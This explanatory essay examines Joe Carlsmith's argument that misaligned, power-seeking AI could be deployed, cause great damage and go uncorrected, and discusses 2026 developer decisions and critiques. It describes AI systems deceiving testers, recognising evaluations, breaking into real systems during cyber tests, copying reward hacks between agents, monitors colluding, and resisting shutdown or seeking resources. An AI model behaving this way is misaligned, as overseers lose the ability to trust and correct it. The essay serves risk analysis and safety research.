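# Joe Carlsmith on why misaligned AI might be deployed, do great damage and go uncorrected

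## What do the later premises claim?

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that artificial agents will gain power their designers never meant them to have, keep it, and leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. The worry arises because money, computing power, influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal. An agent that is capable enough to notice this, and whose goal is wrong in some way, may therefore have reason to pursue these things and to get around anyone who tries to stop it. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

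Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher with an Oxford doctorate who worked on risks from AI at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that is now Coefficient Giving. According to *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile by the research organisation Forethought, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, a document about how the model should behave.

In April 2021, Carlsmith released a long report that broke the worry into separate steps so that critics could point to the one they reject. He gave each step a probability and set the deadline at 2070. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he told his student audience that he used that year to remind them that they would live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The steps are that people learn to build powerful AI agents, have strong reasons to do so,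 find it hard to make them safe, use some unsafe ones anyway, suffer serious failures and do not manage to correct them. The later premises cover what happens once unsafe systems are in use.

### Which systems, and which failures

Carlsmith limits the argument to what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan as agents, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their model is good enough for them to predict the effects of, say, gaining more computing power or being switched off.

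AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't necessarily following a plan itself. Carlsmith's criteria don't require superintelligence, though. A system outstanding only at hacking could meet them, and so could a group of narrower programs that together act as one planner.

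Carlsmith uses "misaligned behaviour" to mean unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. In the talk, he compares an employee who gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence, with one who steals from the firm in some clever way, which is misalignment. Most misaligned behaviour could not threaten everybody. He imagines an AI system that should supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. That may do a lot of harm, but it becomes *power-seeking* only if the system also does something like break into other computers to improve its calculations, or resist the engineers who try to take it off the grid. The "PS" in the terms that follow stands for this unintended kind of power-seeking.

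A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not seek power in such ways on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on any input it will in fact receive. Suppose a firm's accounting system would copy itself to outside servers and start moving money only if it obtained the master password to the bank's payment network. If it never gets the password, the system is practically PS-aligned but not fully PS-aligned.

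In a second version of the story, a merger puts the password within the system's reach in the sixth year. By Carlsmith's definition, this second system was practically PS-misaligned from its first day, although for five years nobody could have told it apart from the first by watching its behaviour.

"Input" means information that arrives through the channels the designers intended. Tampering with the system's internals does not count. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not withstand brain surgery. He grants that practical alignment is what matters in the end, but full alignment is attractive because nobody has to predict or control which inputs the system receives. With anything less, the developers have to make the system behave well on some range of inputs and keep its inputs within that range, and they need more control if the range is narrower.

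A system is deployed when it leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world, including through people who follow its advice. In practice this is often gradual, but Carlsmith treats it as a single moment, like a product launch. He also allows for "unintentional deployment", where a system breaks out of its test environment. Correction means noticing that a system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting or keeping that power. This may be as easy as shutting down a program that has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, or as hard as finding every copy of a program on an unknown number of computers.

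Disempowerment is the permanent, unintended loss of power by nearly all humans to one or more AI systems. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't require a single ruler, since chimpanzees are powerless beside humans even though no one human governs the world.

### The six premises and their credences

The table lists the premises in plain words, with the credence (subjective probability of being true) that Carlsmith gave each one in 2021. The last column gives the running product of these credences.

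| | By 2070: | Credence, given all earlier premises | Chance that this and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned in use are much harder to build than ones that would not be, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
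| 4 | Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and together they do more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars). | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence is conditional on the premises before it. The 65% for premise 4 is the probability that it holds if the first three premises do, and the probability that all four hold is about 14%. Likewise, the 40% for premise 5 assumes that the first four premises hold. Carlsmith's overall estimate that AI will disempower humanity was a little over 5%.

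Carlsmith thinks premise 4 is considerably more likely if premises 2 and 3 are true, because people are then probably building systems that are both unsafe and tempting to use. A reader who rejects premise 3 therefore can't simply adopt his 65% estimate for premise 4.

Multiplying only the last three credences gives about 25%, which is the chance of catastrophe by 2070 for someone who grants the first three premises and shares the rest of Carlsmith's numbers. Most of the gap between that and 5% therefore comes from doubts about the first three premises. To check his framing, Carlsmith also rebuilt the argument from three premises. This version combined the later premises into one, that deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. He gave that premise 20%, without first assuming strong incentives to build such systems, and again reached about 5% overall.

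He asked readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. His total ranged from roughly 1% to 40% when he used low and high guesses for the premises, and he would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that have the same outcome without satisfying every premise. He has since raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith discusses premise 6 only briefly. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in loosely defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He stresses the word *unintentional* when describing the disempowerment because sharing power with AI agents may be the right course, especially if they are conscious and cooperative. If humanity does share power, he wants it to choose to do so knowingly, rather than be forced to by systems it failed to control.

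### How much premises 4 and 5 add

Premise 3 could be true even if the consequences were modest. Carlsmith concedes that some misaligned power-seeking is not especially harmful, and gives an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel of a robot policeman that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as it is told. Premises 4 and 5 add the claim that the failures become very large.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He observes that money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the argument must show that a wide range of AI agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. He finds that the leading arguments do not establish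 this. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned on many definitions, but that would be no reason to fear it.

He is right that the usefulness of power does not by itself establish premise 5. But his standard may be somewhat too demanding. In the 2021 wording, the power-seeking has to reach the scale of disempowerment *in aggregate*, so no single system has to aim at ruling the world. Many partial seizures of power would be enough if they added up to disempowerment and humans could not reverse them. That is a lot to require, which is why so much of the later argument depends on whether humans would correct the problem.

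### The versions of the text

The argument has three main versions. The first is the April 2021 report. The second, on the preprint server arXiv, keeps the original credences and adds author's notes dated May 2022 that record the higher overall estimate. The third, which Carlsmith announced in March 2023, is less than half as long. It became the chapter "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited for Oxford University Press. Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

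The chapter words premises 4 and 5 more briefly. Thorstad reproduces them with his own labels: some misaligned systems "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways", and the problem "will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity". This version omits the trillion-dollar figure and the words "in aggregate". These omissions are weak evidence that the claims changed, because the arXiv abstract uses the same short wording even though the full premises in the body include the dollar figure. Each premise is still conditional on those before it, as Thorstad notes, though he treats them as unconditional for his own purposes.

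In the conclusion of the shorter version, Carlsmith puts the overall risk above 10%, which is higher than the product of his six credences from 2021. Either he had come to think some step was more likely, or he was giving more weight to routes outside the six premises, but we can't tell which from the total alone.

### Where deployment comes in

None of the six premises is specifically about deployment, although the report has a whole chapter on it. The 2021 wording of premise 4 starts with systems that people have already deployed. In the talk, Carlsmith made the deployment step explicit. His fourth claim there was that "we will, in fact, deploy misaligned systems" and that serious failures will follow.

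Premise 4 therefore requires several events: somebody deploys an unsafe system or lets one escape, the system meets inputs on which it seeks power, and the combined damage passes a trillion dollars. Carlsmith's 65% covers all of these, and he gives no separate probability for deployment. A critic who expects developers to keep such systems in the laboratory must therefore lower the probability of premise 4 or deny the part of premise 3 about systems that look attractive to deploy.

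The chapter on deployment bears on both of those premises, since it contains his reasons for thinking that an unsafe system could look attractive and that somebody would then use it. His chapter on correction bears on premises 4 and 5. Every smaller failure that people catch and learn from makes a trillion-dollar one less likely, and part of his 35% doubt about premise 4 comes from expecting a good number of these early warnings. If the damage reaches that scale anyway, correction would have to keep it from growing into the disempowerment in premise 5.

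The later premises start from premise 3, in which Carlsmith compares the difficulty of building an APS system that will not seek power in unintended ways once it is in use with that of building one that will, but that looks good enough to use. He expected *full* PS-alignment to be very difficult. He was much less sure about practical PS-alignment, which depends on a system's abilities, objectives and circumstances together, and this is a large part of why he gave the premise a probability no higher than 40%. If the first kind of system is much harder to build than the second, the useful systems that are ready soonest will tend to be unsafe. But people may not release them. Carlsmith notes that we would expect people not to fly if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air.

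## Why would anyone deploy an AI system that may seek power, even after warnings?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives considerable weight to the objection that developers would hold back unsafe systems. If nobody can give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects the robots to sell badly rather than kill large numbers of cats. Failures are also expensive for the manufacturer. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 (Carlsmith dates them to 2017) led to about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. People who release something that could kill everyone also put themselves and their families at risk.

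Carlsmith worries about a system that does its work very well and passes its tests, but that will seek power on some input it receives later. He doesn't expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that is obviously misbehaving.

### How a developer decides

Carlsmith imagines decision-makers choosing whether to deploy, further test, retrain or scrap an APS system that is in fact practically PS-misaligned. Their choice depends on how likely they think the system is to be misaligned, and on what they expect to gain or lose in either case.

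Developers may misjudge a system because they put too little effort into testing it, have poor tools for doing so, or are deceived by it, or because it faces very different situations in use. They may want to deploy it for profit, power, prestige, the excitement of discovery, cures for diseases or a lead over competitors, though they also risk lawsuits, regulation, lost sales and harm to themselves and others. Even a misaligned system can bring some of these benefits. A firm could earn money from it for years before anything went wrong, and might expect to contain any trouble.

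Carlsmith gives no numbers for this, but an invented example shows how a firm might weigh the decision. Suppose a firm gains 10 units by deploying an aligned system, loses 100 by deploying a misaligned one, and gains nothing by waiting. By its own accounting, it should deploy if it thinks the chance of misalignment is below about 9%. If the firm would instead lose 10 units by waiting, because a rival would get ahead, the threshold rises to about 18%.

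Now suppose that misalignment would do society 10,000 units of harm and waiting would do it none. The threshold falls to about 0.1%. If a firm estimates the risk at 5%, deploying the system would be sensible for the firm but very reckless toward everyone else.

### What makes a bad decision more likely

The gap between those thresholds is what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people who have no part in the decision. Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions but admits an important difference: the developers of a sufficiently dangerous AI system could die from it quite soon, while emitters hardly suffer from their own emissions. That risk may not deter developers much if each deployment adds only slightly to the total danger. Carlsmith points out that people have knowingly risked their lives for power, national strength and even scientific discovery.

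Competition makes the problem worse because work on safety takes time that a firm could spend making its systems more capable. If one firm cuts back on safety to get ahead, the others have a reason to do the same, which puts more pressure on the first. But Carlsmith says we shouldn't assume this will happen. Pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first but have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces prevent it.

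How reassuring this is depends on whether AI developers face similar constraints. In a March 2026 essay on capability restraint, his term for slowing or limiting AI development to give safety work time, Carlsmith argues that the law should require developers to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to have a neutral third party certify these cases. He calls this "vastly more than AI companies currently need to do". If he is right, the pharmaceutical industry shows what regulation could achieve with AI, but gives little reason to expect AI to be safe without it.

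The number of developers also matters, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a serious failure. If twenty developers could each deploy a dangerous system, and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back would be only about 36%. In reality, their choices are not independent. Carlsmith notes that the best-resourced developers may also tend to be more responsible, which would help as long as they stay ahead.

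The best closed models are not very far ahead of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used its own index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

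As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier could be larger. Benchmark scores don't show whether a model is misaligned. But the figures suggest that when a cautious company makes a new capability public, many people who are less cautious will have something comparable within about half a year.

Carlsmith thinks a central reason to expect people to deploy such a system is that it would be useful. He asks us to imagine that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory, where they design vaccines, cancer cures and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. They do not care about helping people, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more of what they want. At first the laboratory contains them well.

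Then a pandemic begins, and everyone knows that the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. A politician who takes their advice wins a senate race against one who doesn't. Carlsmith thinks it would become harder and harder to refuse their help, even for people who understood the danger, and that each new use would give the chimpanzees opportunities that nobody had tested. The analogy can't show that AI systems will want power, because the chimpanzees' desire for power is an assumption of the story. But it is a fairly convincing account of why people might use such systems if they existed.

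This can happen without deception. A system could sincerely behave well in every test, then behave badly when it meets new inputs or gains new abilities after deployment. But an APS system with long-term objectives might also want to be deployed, since it would then have more influence on the world. That would give it a reason to be helpful in tests and to persuade its developers that it shared their aims. Carlsmith adds that it might also appeal to their moral concern for it, whether or not it deserved that concern. He expects early attempts at deception to be as easy to spot as a child's lies, but catching them would not prove that people could catch deception by a system much cleverer than themselves.

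### Would early warnings be enough?

If weak systems lie to their operators or break out of test environments, people can learn from this before stronger systems exist. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in comparatively weak systems. He thinks they are quite likely if alignment is a real problem, and that earlier ones are better because they leave more time to respond.

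Carlsmith quotes Ben Garfinkel, who said in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Garfinkel added that they would have time to work on solutions, and that presumably or hopefully they "won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing". Carlsmith thinks relying on this is overoptimistic, for three reasons.

One reason is that developers can notice a problem without solving it, and a repair may only hide the fault. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. It could even learn from the training which lies those are.

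Another reason is that more capable systems are better at predicting what will get them caught. There might be fewer warnings even though the systems' objectives had not improved, and people might conclude that the earlier trouble came from a lack of intelligence. Carlsmith suggests that the period of obvious misbehaviour could be very short, because understanding the benefits of power is closely related to understanding the consequences of being caught.

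In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal states, investigators found that in 43% of the test transcripts, the model recognised that it was being tested and this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three slightly earlier models were between 32% and 36%. This is what we would expect if Carlsmith is right that more capable systems are harder to test. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The figures therefore do not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when nobody is testing it.

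Carlsmith's remaining reason is that some developers will go ahead anyway, because they rate the risk lower than others do or are willing to take it. He thinks it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious developers will know that existing systems would seek power in certain realistic circumstances, and that people will keep using those systems.

He again compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, emissions were still a growing problem. Carlsmith admits that harm from AI may be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to whoever caused it. These differences are large, because a regulator can act much faster against one company whose product has just broken into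 a bank than against millions of emitters whose effects take decades to appear. Carlsmith also credits Garfinkel with the point that a company can recall a product quickly.

The analogy is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to obvious failures. It works better for failures that a system hides or that are hard to attribute, and for cases where a developer that stopped would be overtaken by one that continued.

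### A race between two countries

People often describe this last situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith argues in the March 2026 essay that a race to build superintelligence may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, country A thinks that building superintelligence first carries a 50% chance of human extinction, and that the chance is 60% if its rival B builds it first. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%.

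To see what A should do, score extinction as 0 and a world in which A has won as 1. Let *m* be the value to A of the shared outcome if neither country rushes and humanity survives, and let *r*, which lies between 0 and 1, be the value to A of surviving in a world that B leads. A's expected scores are then:

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.9*m* | 0.4*r* |
| A rushes | 0.5 | between 0.4*r* and 0.5 |

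If B rushes, A should rush too, because the worst A could then expect is 0.4*r*. If B holds back, A does better by also holding back whenever 0.9*m* is greater than 0.5, which means *m* must be above about 0.56. If A values the shared outcome halfway between its own victory and B's, this condition holds whenever *r* is greater than one ninth. So A can strongly dislike the idea of a world led by B and still prefer restraint, provided it trusts B to hold back.

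If B sees things the same way, there are two stable outcomes, one where both rush and one where both hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a country that assumes its rival will race may cause a race. The same extinction risks can also produce a prisoner's dilemma. If A thinks a victory for B would be no better than extinction, *r* is 0 and the halfway value of *m* is 0.5. Holding back then scores at most 0.45, so A rushes whatever B does.

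The table assumes that two countries rushing is no more dangerous than one. Carlsmith notes that if A's rushing adds enough to the risk from B's rushing, the only rational outcome may be for both to hold back. But the extra risk might have to be large. If *r* is 0.5 and A has an even chance of winning the race, A should hold back against a rushing rival only if the total risk of extinction exceeds about 73%.

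The model no longer holds if one country sees no risk. If B thinks extinction is impossible, it expects a score of 1 from rushing while A holds back, and only *m* from holding back too. A's promise to hold back therefore gives B no reason to do the same, whereas in a stag hunt it would. B may not even want the agreement that it would want in a prisoner's dilemma. If B values the shared outcome halfway between its own victory and A's, and thinks it is more likely than A to win, it prefers a race to a joint slowdown. Once A knows that B will rush, A's best choice may be to rush as well, even though A sees the danger clearly.

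### What developers did in 2026

Developers have sometimes limited a model's release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. An online summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), *Section 4a*, quotes Anthropic as calling it the company's best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable system can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

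The restraint did not last long for models of this class. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that pass some sensitive queries to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites the good such models could do in software security and medical research as a reason for the release, and describes the safeguards as a way to release the model "both safely and quickly". However, the safeguards mainly address misuse by people rather than misaligned objectives.

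Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September was a better test of Carlsmith's argument. By then the company knew that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. The company disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed.

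In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing these disclosures, but still released the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the risk is low because the expected harm from known misalignment is low, severe hidden misalignment in all contexts is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known problems. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Three weeks after Fable 5.1, the company released Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model again put the risk at low.

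None of this shows that Anthropic knowingly released a system that would seek power. Claude had been told that the targets were simulated, so it is hard to say how far the break-ins came from bad objectives. In Carlsmith's decision model, Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose but stayed below the level at which it would have stopped. That is weaker than what he predicts, but it supports his doubt that a warning will be enough to stop releases. The fourth incident also went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had complete transcripts of the tests.

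OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the same pressures in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote on 6 September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki considered Astra significantly better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he also reported that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on its main monitoring method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

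His statement is about training ever stronger models, and the words "for much longer" leave some room to continue. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He also explains that OpenAI is working towards self-improving AI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier of research. But he calls racing ahead at all costs absurd and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training that year. So at least one leading developer has recognised much of the danger and acted on it to some extent, but competition still gives it a reason to continue.

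Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025. He thought then that the technology the company was developing had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that race pressures could lead Anthropic, like any other company, to develop it dangerously. In his view, the direct benefits of superintelligence could not justify anyone building it with current knowledge. He thought the only viable justification was that someone else would build it otherwise, which is the same competitive pressure he had warned about in 2021.

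He joined because he thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm and that his background suited him to work on Claude's constitution. He also wanted to see first-hand how such companies make decisions. He planned to accept shares in the company, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and for his family. He acknowledged this gave him a conflict of interest, and said he might give up the shares later.

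This financial interest seems unlikely to explain his support for restraint, which could cost him money. It is a better reason to be cautious about his judgement that Anthropic is good for the world, or that it should not shut down unilaterally. He thought the company might at some point have to drop out of the race to do the right thing, and wished he were more confident that it would do so.

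## How could the failures grow to a trillion dollars of damage?

Premise 4 requires misaligned power-seeking by deployed APS systems to have a high impact by 2070. Carlsmith suggests a rough threshold of more than $1 trillion of total damage, in 2021 dollars. For comparison, he cites estimates of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

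Carlsmith bases his 65% estimate largely on the same competitive pressures and differences in caution that make deployment likely. He is also pessimistic about international coordination, and he doubts that developers will bear all the harm from failures, since he thinks the greatest harms fall on the long-term future.

The remaining 35% reflects three reasons the damage might stay below a trillion dollars. People may respond well enough to the warning shots that Carlsmith expects first. The systems that seek power may also have limited abilities or short time horizons. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to acquire and use extra computing power, even if that would help. Finally, companies, regulators and the public have strong incentives to prevent losses this large.

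### What counts towards the total

Damage from attacks directed by people does not count toward the trillion dollars, because Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as coming from a problem with the system's own objectives. If a criminal tells an AI system to rob a bank and it does, the developers did not intend the theft, but the bad objective was the criminal's. If the system then copied itself to other computers so that the criminal could not switch it off, any damage from that would count. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also treat misuse separately, but note that it may be no less dangerous.

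No known incident comes near a trillion dollars of damage. Bales and colleagues mentioned pedestrians killed by self-driving cars and AI-generated images in misinformation campaigns, but judged that such harms were not catastrophic in scale. Neither is a clear case of power-seeking. The four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests are closer in kind, but also fell far short of the threshold. A single loss equal to six Katrinas would be hard to miss, while small losses that nobody had traced to an AI system's objectives would be harder to count. There is no sign so far that such losses add up to much.

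### Many failures or one takeover

The damage can come from many unrelated systems. Carlsmith's only time limit is 2070, so losses of $50 billion a year for twenty years would be enough. One of his reasons for doubt is that everyone wants to avoid a trillion-dollar loss. That reason is weaker when the damage is spread across many products, because a company whose product causes one ten-thousandth of it has much less incentive to be careful.

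Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable AI systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth. He thinks this would be true even if no system was ahead of the rest. Discussions of AI risk have often centred instead on a single system that comes to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a unipolar scenario.

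In a later essay on when to worry about power-seeking, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways several systems could go wrong. They might coordinate, as when a system that should be monitoring another approves behaviour it can recognise as dangerous. Or they might fail independently. If one company's model started seeking power and people asked a second company's model to help stop it, the second model might start pursuing its own aims too.

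Both stories need more explanation than a story about one system. If the systems coordinate, why are they able to, and why would they prefer a deal with each other to one with humans? If they don't, why do they all fail before people can deal with the first failure? The last question is serious for disempowerment but matters less for premise 4, because damage from a failure in 2045 still counts toward the total in 2060, even if people corrected the system within a week.

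### How a system could gain power

Carlsmith discusses several ways a system might gain power, partly to show that wanting power is very different from getting it. The table lists five of them, with the limits he mentions.

| Means | How it could help | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It pays for most of the other means. | The amount a system can earn or steal depends on its starting position, its abilities and its competitors. |
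| Computing power | A system could run faster, run more copies of itself or train new systems. | Demand for computers may be high, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. |
| Hacking | It could provide money, information and control of machines. | Success depends on the cyber defences of the time. |
| Automated infrastructure | A system could use factories, laboratories or vehicles without human help. | Infrastructure that needs human workers is harder to control, though there may be less of it by then. |
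| Human labour | People can do what the system's machines cannot. | The system has to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them. |

A system might also gain social influence, for example by steering political debate or weakening the institutions that would oppose it. Carlsmith gives no separate limit on this, but he notes that seeking power of any kind is harder once people have noticed and are trying to stop it. A system could hide behind a shell company or impersonate a human, but a research laboratory or a factory would be harder to hide.

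Copies of one system may be able to share information and work together much better than human groups can, which Carlsmith thought in 2021 could be a substantial advantage. His later essay adds that copies won't necessarily share goals, since each might want power for itself, as clones of a selfish person would. Systems with different goals would also have to divide whatever they gained, which makes cooperation less attractive.

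Some of these routes are peaceful. A system might become very powerful mostly by selling useful goods and services, and this might cause little damage measurable in dollars. A wave of clumsy thefts, however, could do more than a trillion dollars of damage without bringing disempowerment much closer. So the trillion-dollar threshold is an imperfect guide to how much power AI systems have gained.

### The defences of the time

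Whether any of this works depends on the opposition as well as on the system's abilities. Carlsmith notes that a system that outperforms the best individual humans may not outperform large organisations equipped with the best technology, which would probably include AI. Defenders could use narrow programs that do not plan, systems with short time horizons, and capable agents that behave well in at least some settings. In the later essay, he adds that a laboratory's older models could improve its security and help monitor a new one. Other misaligned systems might also obstruct the attempt if they did not join it.

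But these defences are less useful if the defenders share the faults of the systems they guard against. Carlsmith expects alignment to be highly correlated between copies of the same model, and somewhat correlated between models that different companies trained by similar methods. If a firm uses a second copy of a model to check the first, a flaw in the model's objectives may affect both.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

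Failures could also become correlated if agents pick up bad behaviour from each other's work. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

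Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Its instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence that told the teams a submission would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

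When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still broke the rule.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

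These results are a good reason not to estimate the risk from a group by testing one agent. If sixteen agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, we would expect about one cheat. If the other fifteen saw that cheat accepted and copied it at the rate Vaid found, there would be about fifteen, even though the model was the same.

The spread had limits, though. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so different models may not fail together. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models copy cheats may depend on the setting.

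The study supports the narrow claim that one failure can become many when agents share their work, but it shows very little about power-seeking. The agents did not try to gain resources, keep influence or avoid correction, and all the tasks were programming problems with one bad test. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. It also isn't clear that the agents had bad objectives, since many wrote in their reasoning that the team seemed to allow the cheat.

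### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Thorstad objects after examining the leading arguments that AI agents would seek power strongly enough to disempower humanity. He first considers the argument that training will produce badly misaligned systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI system that is asked to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that we should not assume advanced systems will understand instructions so crudely. He is probably right that they will understand what people mean, but many of Vaid's agents cheated despite a plain rule against it. An agent's answer in a conversation is also weak evidence of what it would do given a real opportunity.

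Thorstad then turns to power-seeking theorems, particularly one that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which has a reward. They shuffle the rewards among the states. If one choice leads to more options than another, at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. Shutdown is a state with no way out, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

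Thorstad has three objections. The first is that an agent can resist being shut down without wanting to rule anybody. In the second, he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Since Dreamland offers plenty of options, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If that is true, the danger is easy to avoid. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is little better than being shut down, we can't predict much about what it will do by counting its options.

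Thorstad's remaining objection is that training does not pick an agent's values by shuffling them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he is no more likely to commit a crime against her just because there are many others he could commit.

The best available reply to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), though it is only partial and responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first position as the second.

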